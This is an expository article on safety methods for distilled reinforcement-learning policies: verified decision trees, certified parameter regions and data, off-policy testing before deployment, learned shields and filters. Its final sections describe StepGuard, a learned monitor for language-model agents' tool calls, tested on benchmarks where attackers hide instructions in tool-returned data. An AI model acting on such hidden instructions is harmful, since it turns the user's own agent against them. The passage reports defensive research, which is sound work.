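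Proving anything about a neural network is hard because each output depends on thousands of weights. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) therefore distills networks into decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of simple tests to the state, such as whether a ball's height is below 5, until it reaches a leaf that contains an action. All the states that lead to the same leaf form a region with flat sides, so a program can check them together.

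Their algorithm, VIPER, is a version of DAgger. Before training each new tree, the program resamples the collected data so that each state s appears in proportion to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the teacher would receive if it took action a in state s and then continued as usual, and V(s) is the total if it took its own choice of action instead. The difference is therefore the reward the teacher would lose by taking the worst action in that state. In Pong, this loss is small while the ball is far away, because the player can still correct a wrong move, and large just before the ball arrives. A planner that simulates every action already has these values. For a network that outputs only probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability instead.

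A constructed task shows the benefit of weighting each mistake by the reward it loses. One copy disagrees with the teacher in a single state and earns nothing, while another disagrees in almost every state and earns nearly as much as the teacher. Counting disagreements favours the first copy, but the weighted loss favours the second. The weighted version of DAgger also has a proven bound on how much reward the copy loses relative to the teacher, but the proof requires a convex loss, which decision trees don't have.

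The weighting makes the trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, with positions and speeds extracted from the screen, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while ordinary DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

Bastani and colleagues then proved a different property for each of four trees:

| Task | Tree size | Proven property | Model of the environment |
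|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Small changes to the state do not change the action, at five sampled states | None |
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes before a repair | The player never misses the ball | Exact, piecewise linear |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for the first 10 steps | Linear approximation |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 3 nodes | The system returns to its target from nearby states | Polynomial approximation |

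The Atari proof needs no model because it ignores what happens after the action. This kind of robustness is useful when sensors are noisy, but a tree that always moved the paddle up would be perfectly robust and play badly. The tree was also faster to check than a neural network. Each state took just under 3 seconds, while a verification tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

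### A perfect score and a missed ball

In toy Pong, a single player's paddle guards the bottom of the screen, and there are walls on the other three sides. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If so, the argument repeats after each return, and the player never loses. Because the tree and the ball's motion are both piecewise linear, they could write the claim as a set of linear inequalities. They then used the Z3 solver to search for a starting state that would make the claim false.

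Verification found a flaw in the tree. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The tree had played perfectly in ordinary tests. The original network did not make this mistake, so distillation had introduced it, though the network may have had other flaws that Bastani and colleagues had no way to check for. They had tested the network over 50 games. Even 50 perfect games by the tree would have shown only that it loses fewer than 6% of games, at 95% confidence.

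The counterexample also showed where to repair the tree. The researchers added one test at the top to select a safer action in that part of the state space, and Z3 then proved that the player never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. Each check took less than 5 seconds.

The proof for the moving cart-pole is much weaker because it uses a linear approximation of the dynamics and covers only 10 steps. The cart-pole policy in Bastani's shielding experiments passed its 200-step test but failed in longer runs, so 10 safe steps are little evidence that a policy will stay safe in a long run.

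The balancing task is the closest example of removing a runtime simulator, because its teacher was a controller that used a dynamics model to optimise 50 steps ahead. Bastani and colleagues chose this teacher after finding that their network and the tree copied from it were not stable, meaning that both kept the pole from falling but did not bring the system to rest at its target. The tree copied from the controller had three nodes, with a linear formula for the action in each leaf.

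Near the target, the tree uses only one of these formulas, so a standard proof from control theory can be applied. A program looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. If it finds one, every path that starts in a suitable region around the target must end at the target. The verified region includes all states within 0.03 of the target in each of the four coordinates, which is less than 2 degrees for the pole's angle. The proof applies to the student alone, with no planner at run time, but it covers only a small region and an approximate model.

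Larger tasks are harder. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes that earned 96% of the network's reward, but Bastani and colleagues did not report a safety proof for it. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER's trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the teacher well. VIPER's trees may also be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

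### Keeping the parameters in a verified region

A program can also keep the student safe throughout training. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) copies a neural network into a policy that uses a different linear formula in each part of the state space. DAgger supplies the training states. Finding all safe parameters at once is usually too hard, so before each training step the program verifies a region around the current parameters where every policy is safe. After the step, it moves the parameters back into that region if they have left it. The region only has to be larger than one step to avoid restricting training.

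For example, in Simchowitz and colleagues' unstable system A, each step multiplies a deviation by 1.2 + k, where k is the student's only parameter. A verifier could certify every k from −2.1 to −0.3, because the deviation then shrinks by at least 10% per step. If training moved k from −0.35 to −0.2 to match the teacher more closely, the program would set it to −0.3.

The example also shows why the model matters. In system B, each step multiplies the deviation by k − 0.95, so every k in the certified region would make it grow by at least 25% per step.

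The guarantee in the 2020 paper covers a fixed number of steps and depends on a model of the dynamics. In that paper, the verified policy shields a network that is still learning. The verified policy could also run by itself, since the proof covers its own actions, but its linear formulas alone would have to perform well enough.

Updating a policy can invalidate an earlier proof of its safety. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) presents a related method that prevents this by certifying a range around each parameter of a safe neural network. Any network whose parameters all stay within their ranges chooses a safe action in every state where an unsafe one exists. Engineers can then continue training for a new task, while the program moves any parameter that leaves its range back to the nearest limit.

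To verify the whole box, the program calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. It starts with the range of each parameter and works out the possible range of every output. If at most M actions are safe in any state, it requires the safe actions to have a total probability above

M / (M + 1)

With three safe actions out of four, their total probability must exceed 75%. At least one safe action then has a probability above 25%, while the unsafe action has less than 25%, so the network's most probable action is safe. The condition is stricter than necessary, so some safe networks fail it.

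Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes to avoid. They trained networks on one layout and then continued training them on another with different holes. After ordinary training on the second layout, only one network in ten still avoided the holes in the first. With the box, all ten did, and they also reached the goal in the second layout every time. On a larger 8-by-8 grid, the box slightly reduced performance on the new task.

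This proof needs a correct label for every state-action pair, showing whether the action could lead directly to an unsafe state, but it doesn't need a full model of the dynamics. Labelling every pair requires a finite list of states, which a robot with continuous sensor readings does not have. The labels also cover only the next step, so an action labelled "safe" may still make a crash unavoidable. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield to cover longer-term dangers. A simulator-based shield could supply them offline, and the certified network could then run without the shield.

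The certificate covers only the original task. In the experiment, it guaranteed that the updated network would avoid the old holes, but it gave no guarantee about the new ones.

### Certifying the recordings

Sometimes engineers have only recorded episodes, some of which are unsafe. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) select the safer episodes, certify the selection, and train a student on it by behaviour cloning. They call an episode unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget.

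The method first trains a network to score states, using pairs of short clips labeled to show which clip is safer. It then ranks episodes by their average score. To choose a cutoff in the ranking, it draws 200 episodes at random and obtains a yes-or-no label for whether each one exceeded the budget.

The program starts with the top 15% of the ranking. About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes usually fall in this group. If at most 4 of those 30 are unsafe, the program certifies that no more than 25% of the group is unsafe. If more than 25% were unsafe, the chance of finding 4 or fewer unsafe episodes among the 30 would be less than 10%. The program then tests larger groups until one fails, and uses the last group that passed. If the first group fails, it issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection.

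Each run of the procedure has at most a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate, but more than 10% of the certificates issued can be false. On the Ant task, 6,000 repeated random draws produced only 25 certificates, all of them false. The guarantee still held, because 25 false certificates in 6,000 draws is far below 10%.

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 simulated tasks. The procedure issued certificates for four, and the students' average cost was within the budget on 12. A stronger learning method exceeded the budget on two of the four certified tasks when it trained on all the recordings, but stayed within the budget in all 36 runs when it trained on certified selections.

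Students can be unsafe even when their training data meets the safety limit. In Swimmer, a task with a simulated swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, well within the 25% limit, but the students had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. The paper's discussion describes this selection as certified, although its results list Swimmer among the tasks without a certificate. A certificate would have been correct about the data, but would not have made the students safer. When Haroon and Fleming relaxed the limit to 40%, the procedure certified data for Swimmer. Students trained on one certified selection, of which 33% was unsafe, had an average cost of 96.

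Using only safe episodes was not enough either. Haroon and Fleming cloned every episode that was truly within the budget, and the students still exceeded it on three tasks:

| Task | Budget | Students' average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 20 | 36.8 |
| PointButton2 | 25 | 32.9 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 44.2 |

Haroon and Fleming attribute the large excesses to cloning error. On Swimmer, the amount of data probably mattered too. When the same scoring network selected more data, the average cost fell to 15, and they conclude that the cautious selection had removed data the student needed.

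They also bound the student's extra cost. The bound grows with the square of episode length, as Ross and Bagnell's does for behaviour cloning, and they acknowledge that it is far too loose to certify a student in practice.

A teacher with a working shield would easily pass a test of its recordings, since nearly all of them would be safe, but the Swimmer result suggests that passing would be weak evidence of its student's safety. Engineers also have to test the trained student itself, as Haroon and Fleming did with 2,000 new episodes per student. The tests certified an average cost within the budget for every student on 10 of the 15 tasks. On PointCircle1, two of the five students had average costs of 59.1 and 27.6, while the other three were between 4.7 and 7.3. The properties of their training data were little help in predicting which would fail, so each retrained student needs its own test.

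A student can also stay within the budget on average while exceeding it in many episodes. An earlier test ran 100 episodes per student. Pooled over all the tasks, the upper limit on the chance of exceeding the budget was 22.4% for students trained with the method and 24.3% for students that had learned only from safe episodes.

### When the simulator is wrong

The shielded car that drives towards a wall at 10 m/s starts to brake 10 metres away because it can brake at 5 m/s² in its simulator. On a wet road where it can only brake at 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 metres and hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. A student that copies the teacher perfectly also hits the wall. The teacher's proof was correct for the simulated car, but it doesn't apply to the car on the wet road.

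Neither more tests in the same simulator nor a formal proof based on the same braking model would reveal the problem.

Small errors in a model can also add up over an episode. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, bound the difference between a policy's expected cost in a simulator and in reality. If both have the same starting states, the difference is at most

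cγε / (1 − γ)²

where c is the maximum cost per step, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the average total variation distance between the simulator's next states and the real ones. With c = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 99, although the total discounted cost can never exceed 100. The actual difference may be much smaller, but the student's cost in the simulator no longer guarantees anything useful.

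If engineers later correct the braking value in the simulator, a teacher that still runs the simulator will start braking at 12.5 metres. A student that doesn't take braking strength as an input will keep braking at 10 metres until the engineers retrain it.

### Testing the student before it acts

Real test drives would reveal the error, but the student might crash during them. Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, tests a policy without letting it act, using recordings of a baseline policy that already runs safely in the real system. Engineers train the new policy, called the candidate, in a simulator and freeze it before the test. In distillation, the teacher could be the baseline and the student the candidate.

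The method relies on importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded actions that the candidate is more likely to take. Suppose the baseline overtakes in 10% of cases and the candidate would overtake in 20%. Each recorded overtaking manoeuvre then counts twice, and each decision not to overtake counts 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89 times. Over several steps, the program multiplies these ratios. If wₜ is the product up to step t and cₜ is the recorded cost, the candidate's estimated cost for one recording is

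Σₜ γᵗ wₜ cₜ

The average over many recordings approaches the candidate's true expected cost in the real system. The calculation does not use the simulator, so the simulator's errors cannot make an unsafe candidate more likely to pass.

The weights can grow quickly when the candidate differs from the baseline. If the ratio is 1.2 at every step, the product is about 6 after 10 steps and 83 million after 100. A few recordings would then dominate the average. Tangri and Calliess therefore train the candidate to stay close to the baseline and cap the weights at a fixed maximum.

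The program decides whether the candidate passes by calculating an upper confidence bound on its cost. The method resembles a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit and, before each new recording, bets that the recording's weighted cost will be below the limit. If the candidate's true average cost is at or above the limit, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%. Reaching 100 units is therefore strong evidence that the candidate is safe. The 1% applies no matter how often the program checks, so it can check after each batch of recordings and stop as soon as the candidate passes, unlike in policy repair, where repeated checks weakened the result.

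Engineers who update a system regularly will test many candidates, and even small error probabilities would eventually add up. Dejavu therefore sets a fixed lifetime limit on the error probability and gives successive tests one half, one sixth, one twelfth and so on of it, shares that never add up to more than the whole. In the experiments, the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy, including the initial one, was at most 10% under the theorem's assumptions. A policy is unsafe if its expected total cost exceeds the limit set for that cost.

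### What the test needs from the baseline

The proof requires a safe initial policy, independent recordings, and real dynamics that do not change. It also requires a known maximum cost per step and weights that never exceed their cap. If the program has to cut off large weights, it underestimates the candidate's cost, which makes the test less safe.

The baseline must also sometimes take every action that the candidate might take. This could be a serious problem for a student whose teacher has a shield. Suppose the student would choose a dangerous action 1% of the time in some state, but the teacher's shield always blocks it. The recordings contain no examples of that action, so its cost never enters the estimate. The missing action would lower the average weight from its expected value of 1 to 0.99, but detecting such a small difference may take many recordings. Planners that always choose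 the same action in the same state also make poor baselines, because their recordings contain no alternatives.

The test needs more data when the candidate's expected cost is closer to the limit. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1, the discount factor is 0.99, the cap on the weights is 10 and the cost limit is 10. With an allowed error of 1%, Tangri and Calliess's lower bound requires an average of at least 1,800 long recordings for a candidate with an expected cost of 5, and about 9,100 for one with an expected cost of 9. An inaccurate simulator tends to produce candidates closer to the limit or above it, which increases the amount of data needed but not the risk of a false pass.

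Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that had to avoid hazardous areas, and a small icy grid. The "real" systems were simulations, each paired with a second simulator that was deliberately too optimistic. Dejavu's lifetime guarantee held on all three tasks over 20 runs each. Its policies earned more reward than those of the other safe methods, including SPiDR, which penalises disagreement between simulators. An older test based on recordings was also safe but approved almost no improvement. A method that learned directly in the "real" system earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the safety limit.

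These results are encouraging, but 20 runs alone cannot confirm a 10% limit. Even with no failures in 20 independent runs, the failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The experiments also used up to 10 million steps of "real" data, which would be expensive to collect with a physical robot. Tangri and Calliess call this need for data the method's main limitation.

### Retesting after a correction

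When engineers correct the simulator and retrain the student, the new student becomes another candidate. If the real system has not changed, recordings of the current baseline are still valid. But Dejavu's proof requires that the candidate's training does not depend on the test data, so the engineers need to test the student on recordings they did not use to correct the simulator.

If the road itself has become more slippery, the old recordings no longer describe the real system. The engineers need new recordings from a baseline that is safe on the slippery road, and the old baseline may not be safe there.

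## Keeping a cheaper check at run time

Engineers who cannot show that a student is safe by itself can keep a runtime check and reduce the computation it needs. Hose and colleagues did this by replacing an optimiser with a single simulated plan. In other checks, a fast network learns some or all of the simulator's safety assessment from data and then accepts or rejects each action.

### Imagining the game instead of running it

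The emulator-based shield for Atari games had to save and restore the console's memory before every search. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces the emulator with a world model, a neural network that learns from experience to predict what follows each action. The network compresses the screen images seen so far into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state, the reward and a safety cost. The world model is still a simulator, but it needs only the screen images and simulates many futures in parallel.

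The program also trains a task policy that maximises reward and a safe policy that minimises the safety cost. Before each action, it does the following:

1. It imagines 512 futures of 15 steps each, starting with the proposed action and continuing with the task policy.
2. It adds up the discounted safety costs in each future, then adds an estimate of the cost after the last step.
3. It counts a future as safe if the total is below γ²⁹C, where γ is the discount factor and C is the cost of an unsafe state.
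4. If at least 99% of the futures are safe, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the safe policy acts.

A violation at step t adds γᵗ⁻¹C, so any violation within 30 steps reaches the limit. The estimate in step 2 comes from safety critics, networks that predict the future safety cost of following the task policy from a given state. With them, the shield can estimate costs 30 steps ahead while simulating only 15, which avoids the errors that build up over longer simulations.

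However, a critic predicts an average cost, so its estimate combines how likely a violation is with how soon it would happen. If γ is 0.99, the limit is about 0.75C. A 70% chance of an immediate violation has an expected cost of about 0.7C, which is below the limit and so counts as safe. The program also uses the lower of two critics' estimates to avoid excessive caution, but this makes it more likely to approve an unsafe action.

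The method builds on latent shielding, which also checks a policy inside a world model. In an earlier Atari paper, Goodall and Belardinelli explain that latent shielding labels each imagined state as safe or unsafe, whereas their version predicts a cost, trains a separate safe policy, and adds the critics. Their version also needs no schedule for introducing the shield during training. Their later comparison on five games does not include latent shielding, so it does not measure how much these changes help.

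### What 512 imagined futures can show

Goodall and Belardinelli prove a bound on the error in the estimated probability of staying safe for n steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true value if the number of imagined futures m satisfies

m ≥ (2 / ε²) ln(2 / δ)

and if, in every state, the total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the real one is at most ε / n. They used ε = 0.09, for which 512 futures give a confidence of only about 75% per decision. A confidence of 99% would take about 1,300.

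The condition on the model is harder to meet. For 15 steps, the distance must be at most 0.09 / 15 = 0.006 in every state, including states that are rare in the model's training data. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong and suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety. They prove how much data is enough for a model built by counting transitions between a finite number of states, but not for the neural network they used. The bound also does not cover errors in the critics.

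Even if every assumption holds, an approved action can have a 10% chance of leading to a violation within the horizon if the task policy stays in control. The shield checks again at the next step and may intervene then. But it never confirms that the safe policy could prevent the violation, whereas model predictive shielding confirms this for its backup policy.

### Violations during training

The table shows how many violations each agent committed during 10 million training steps. The agents in the first three columns are all based on DreamerV3. The penalty version automatically adjusts its penalty for violations. IQN and Rainbow are game-playing agents without a world model.

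| Game | No shield | Penalty | Learned shield | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 188,363 | did not converge |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

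The learned shield reduced DreamerV3's violations by 21% in Enduro and 97% in Kung Fu Master. It never lowered the best score by more than two points, and in Seaquest the score rose from 4,860 to 145,550. In Enduro, however, both agents without a world model committed fewer violations than shielded DreamerV3.

Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The counts include the early period, when the world model and critics had learned very little, so they do not measure how often the finished agent breaks a rule. Goodall and Belardinelli could not compare their shield with the emulator-based one because that one was too slow to use during training.

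### When a filter costs no reward

A check that stays on could reduce performance by rejecting useful actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a perfect filter has no such cost in the long run. Its proof starts from the largest set of states in which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is in this set. A perfect filter meets two conditions:

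- it always outputs a safe action;
- it leaves every safe action unchanged.

The first condition ensures that a filtered policy takes only safe actions, so it cannot get more reward than the best safe policy. The second ensures that the filter does not change how the best safe policy behaves, so that policy's reward is still achievable. The highest reward achievable with the filter is therefore that of the best safe policy. The theorem also requires that episodes start inside the safe set and that neither the filter nor the dynamics change.

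Computing a perfect filter is practical only for systems with up to about six continuous state variables. The paper's test robot, a simulated car, has more than 40 observation variables, so the researchers trained a value network to judge safety and a fallback policy to avoid danger. They used these in two filters. The first accepts an action if the value network rates it safe. The second simulates the fallback policy after each proposed action, as in model predictive shielding.

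The simulating filter allowed no violations in two tasks with five training runs each. The value network allowed some, though fewer than occurred in training without a filter, so it failed the first condition. The simulating filter probably fails the second, because it rejects a safe action whenever the fallback policy cannot stop the car in time. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones, so unnecessary rejections don't seem to have reduced reward much in these tasks.

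### A learned filter in a contest

*Turning Safety into Competence* tests a learned filter in a harder setting. Two four-legged robots play a game in which each has to reach the other's end of a small field without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. The filter consists of a critic and a fallback policy, both trained against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. The filter searches for an approved action close to the proposed one and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. It runs 50 times per second on the robot's own computer without simulating a path.

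A perfect filter would prevent every violation from any starting position in its safe set, whatever the opponent did. The paper extends the optimality result to two-player games in which both players have perfect filters, but its own filter is not perfect. With the filter on, violations occurred in 10.0% of simulated games, and in 12.1% of games in a second version where one robot attacks and the other defends. The researchers leave guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question.

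They also added the filter at run time to policies that had trained without it. In the version with an attacker and a defender, the results were mixed:

| Training method | Wins without filter | Wins with filter | Safe games without filter | Safe games with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
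| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| Limit on expected cost | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Same filter in training | not tested | 77.5% | not tested | 87.9% |

Three of the four policies won less often with the filter, and one of those three was no safer. The researchers explain that the filter often interrupted these policies because they had not learned to work with it. A student that has copied a safe teacher should propose fewer unsafe actions, so the filter may lower its win rate less. Engineers who plan to keep a check should still test it together with the student.

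In trials against a human, the robot had violations in two of its ten attacks and in one of its ten defences. With so few trials, the true violation rate for attacks could be as high as 51%, at 95% confidence.

### Building the constraint into the policy

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, take the opposite approach and remove the check. They start with a diffusion policy for a two-armed robot and train it to avoid unsafe contact, such as poking an object with the gripper. Their teacher makes each action's probability proportional to

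original probability × exp(−λ × safety cost)

where λ sets the strength of the constraint. The safety cost depends on the exact positions of objects, which come from the simulator during training, or from a separate vision system for real robots. The student learns to produce the teacher's actions from its ordinary inputs, so at run time it needs neither the positions nor the cost.

This kind of teacher makes unsafe actions less likely but never rules them out. Suppose λ is 3 and the cost function assigns 1 to an unsafe action and 0 to a safe one. The teacher multiplies the unsafe action's probability by e⁻³, or about 0.05, and then renormalizes. If the original policy chose the unsafe action 90% of the time, the teacher still chooses it 31% of the time.

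The student trains on states it reaches itself, as in DAgger. Wu and colleagues found that applying the full constraint at once could change the student so quickly that it reached unfamiliar states and lost its ability to do the task, a failure they call irreversible out-of-distribution collapse. A competent teacher in ordinary DAgger can demonstrate a recovery, but this teacher is the original policy with a penalty added, so it is also unreliable in those states. Training also uses no task reward that could correct the student.

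They avoid the collapse by tightening the constraint gradually. With ten equal rounds and λ = 3, each round multiplies the unsafe action's weight by e⁻⁰·³, or 0.74, and all ten give the same factor of 0.05. They prove a limit on how far an ideal update can move the policy in each round. In their theory, the student also matches the teacher exactly, but only with unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy.

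Over seven simulated tasks, PACT improved both safety and success for four different base policies:

| Base policy | Safe runs before | Safe runs after | Successful runs before | Successful runs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 41% | 65% | 45% | 73% |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 32% | 41% | 27% | 43% |
| RDT-1B | 36% | 62% | 56% | 79% |
| π0.5 | 37% | 62% | 56% | 81% |

These are large gains, but at least 35% of runs still broke a constraint. Wu and colleagues say their method reduces risk but offers no formal guarantee.

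PACT was safer on three of four tasks than a clone of a policy that had the safety cost available while it acted. When pouring water, for example, PACT was safe in 64% of runs, compared with 41% for the clone. When stacking blocks, the clone was safer, at 59% compared with 48%, but completed the task less often.

### Checking several candidates

Moroncelli and Roveda (2026), in *Certify, Then Select*, leave the diffusion policy unchanged and keep a safety check at run time. A diffusion policy can propose many different actions for the same state, so at each decision their method, CAST, draws eight short action sequences, discards any that fail a safety test, and executes the one that a learned critic rates highest. If none passes, CAST uses an ordinary safety filter or a braking manoeuvre.

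The test predicts the robot's motion during the sequence and, in some tasks, during a stop afterwards. It then checks the distance to each hazard, with a margin for prediction errors. CAST therefore still needs a dynamics model at run time, but the model can be very simple. For a robot arm moving a can, it was a linear formula fitted to 2,000 recorded episodes. As long as the prediction errors stay within the margins, every sequence that passes is safe to execute, however bad the critic is.

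In five versions of the can task, the unchanged policy completed the task without breaking the added rule in 0% to 34% of episodes. An ordinary filter raised this to 37% to 61%, and CAST raised it to 70% to 89%. The filter did worse than CAST because its corrections often left the arm in positions from which the policy could not continue. On a simulated quadrotor, the filter kept the quadrotor out of a no-fly zone in every episode, but its corrections made the quadrotor crash in 56% of them.

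CAST depends on the policy proposing at least one safe candidate. If 20% of its candidates pass the test, a batch of eight has an 83% chance of containing at least one that passes. If only 5% pass, the chance falls to 34%. Drawing more candidates helps at first, but it also gives the critic more chances to choose one that it overrates. On a simulated wheeled robot, the success rate fell from 81% with eight candidates to 14% with 1,024.

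A safe sequence can also lead to a dead end where the policy has no safe proposals left. One version of CAST simulates several further decisions for each candidate to avoid such dead ends. This raised success on the wheeled robot from 81% to 99%, but each decision took 10 to 50 times as long. Another version replaces these simulations with a network trained on the controller's own logs, and it succeeded 95% of the time. On the quadrotor, the version with the network succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 93% for the version with simulations.

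This network is a good example of distilling a simulator's results into a check that needs little computation. It only helps choose among sequences that have already passed the safety test, so it cannot let through one that fails. But if a mistake leads the robot into a dead end, the fallback takes over, and the fallback's correction may fail the test.

The fallback was the weakest part. In one task, every episode with a violation included a correction that had failed the safety test, and none of the 554 episodes that used only approved sequences had a violation. In another task, where a pedestrian crossed the robot's path, replacing untested corrections with a tested braking manoeuvre and better calibrating the pedestrian forecast raised success from 60% to 81%. All 50 remaining contacts happened after the robot had stopped, a situation the safety test does not cover. Moroncelli and Roveda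 ran all these tests in simulation.

### A guard for tool calls

Language-model agents act by calling tools, for example to send an email or delete a file, and a simulator of everything those tools affect is rarely available. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to check each tool call before execution. The training program writes a scenario, simulates the tools' responses, and creates safe and unsafe continuations from the same starting history. The guard therefore has to judge each action in context and cannot simply learn that some tools are dangerous.

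At run time, the guard reads the user's request, the tool descriptions, the history so far and the proposed call, and it needs no simulator. Its training labels come from the scenario design and from other language models, not from simulating the consequences of each call, so it is not a copy of a simulator-based check. Errors in those labels can carry over to the guard.

Zheng and colleagues tested the guard with an agent on two benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return. The guard reduced the attacks' average success rate by 77.3%, while the agent's performance on legitimate tasks fell by 2.8 points. On a third benchmark, which uses openly harmful requests, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

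### Wrong students and wrong checks

A run-time check can block unsafe actions that the student policy proposes, so the system carries out only the ones the check misses. Suppose the student proposes one unsafe action in every 1,000 decisions, and the check misses 10% of unsafe actions and blocks 2% of safe ones. Over 10,000 decisions, the check would stop nine of the ten unsafe actions. It would also block about 200 safe ones, so about 96% of its interventions would be unnecessary.

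Engineers can usually trade one kind of error for the other. Zheng and colleagues measured both for several ways of training their guard:

| Training | Unsafe examples missed | Safe examples blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 8.9% | 30.7% |
| With standard reinforcement learning | 11.7% | 24.7% |
| With their balanced version | 13.6% | 21.6% |
| With fixed weights favouring safe examples | 22.5% | 14.6% |

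The right balance depends on what happens after the check blocks an action. An email agent can usually ask the user for confirmation, but a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway may cause a collision. Wrongly blocking an action can also push the policy into unfamiliar states, as in Geiger and Straehle's example of a driving policy that stayed on the side strip.

The calculation above assumes that the check is no worse at catching the student's mistakes than at catching other unsafe actions. If the check and the student learned from the same recordings, they may fail in the same rare states. In the worst case, the check would miss all ten of the student's unsafe proposals, even if it caught 90% of the unsafe actions in a general test. Engineers should therefore measure the check's miss rate on unsafe actions that the student proposes.
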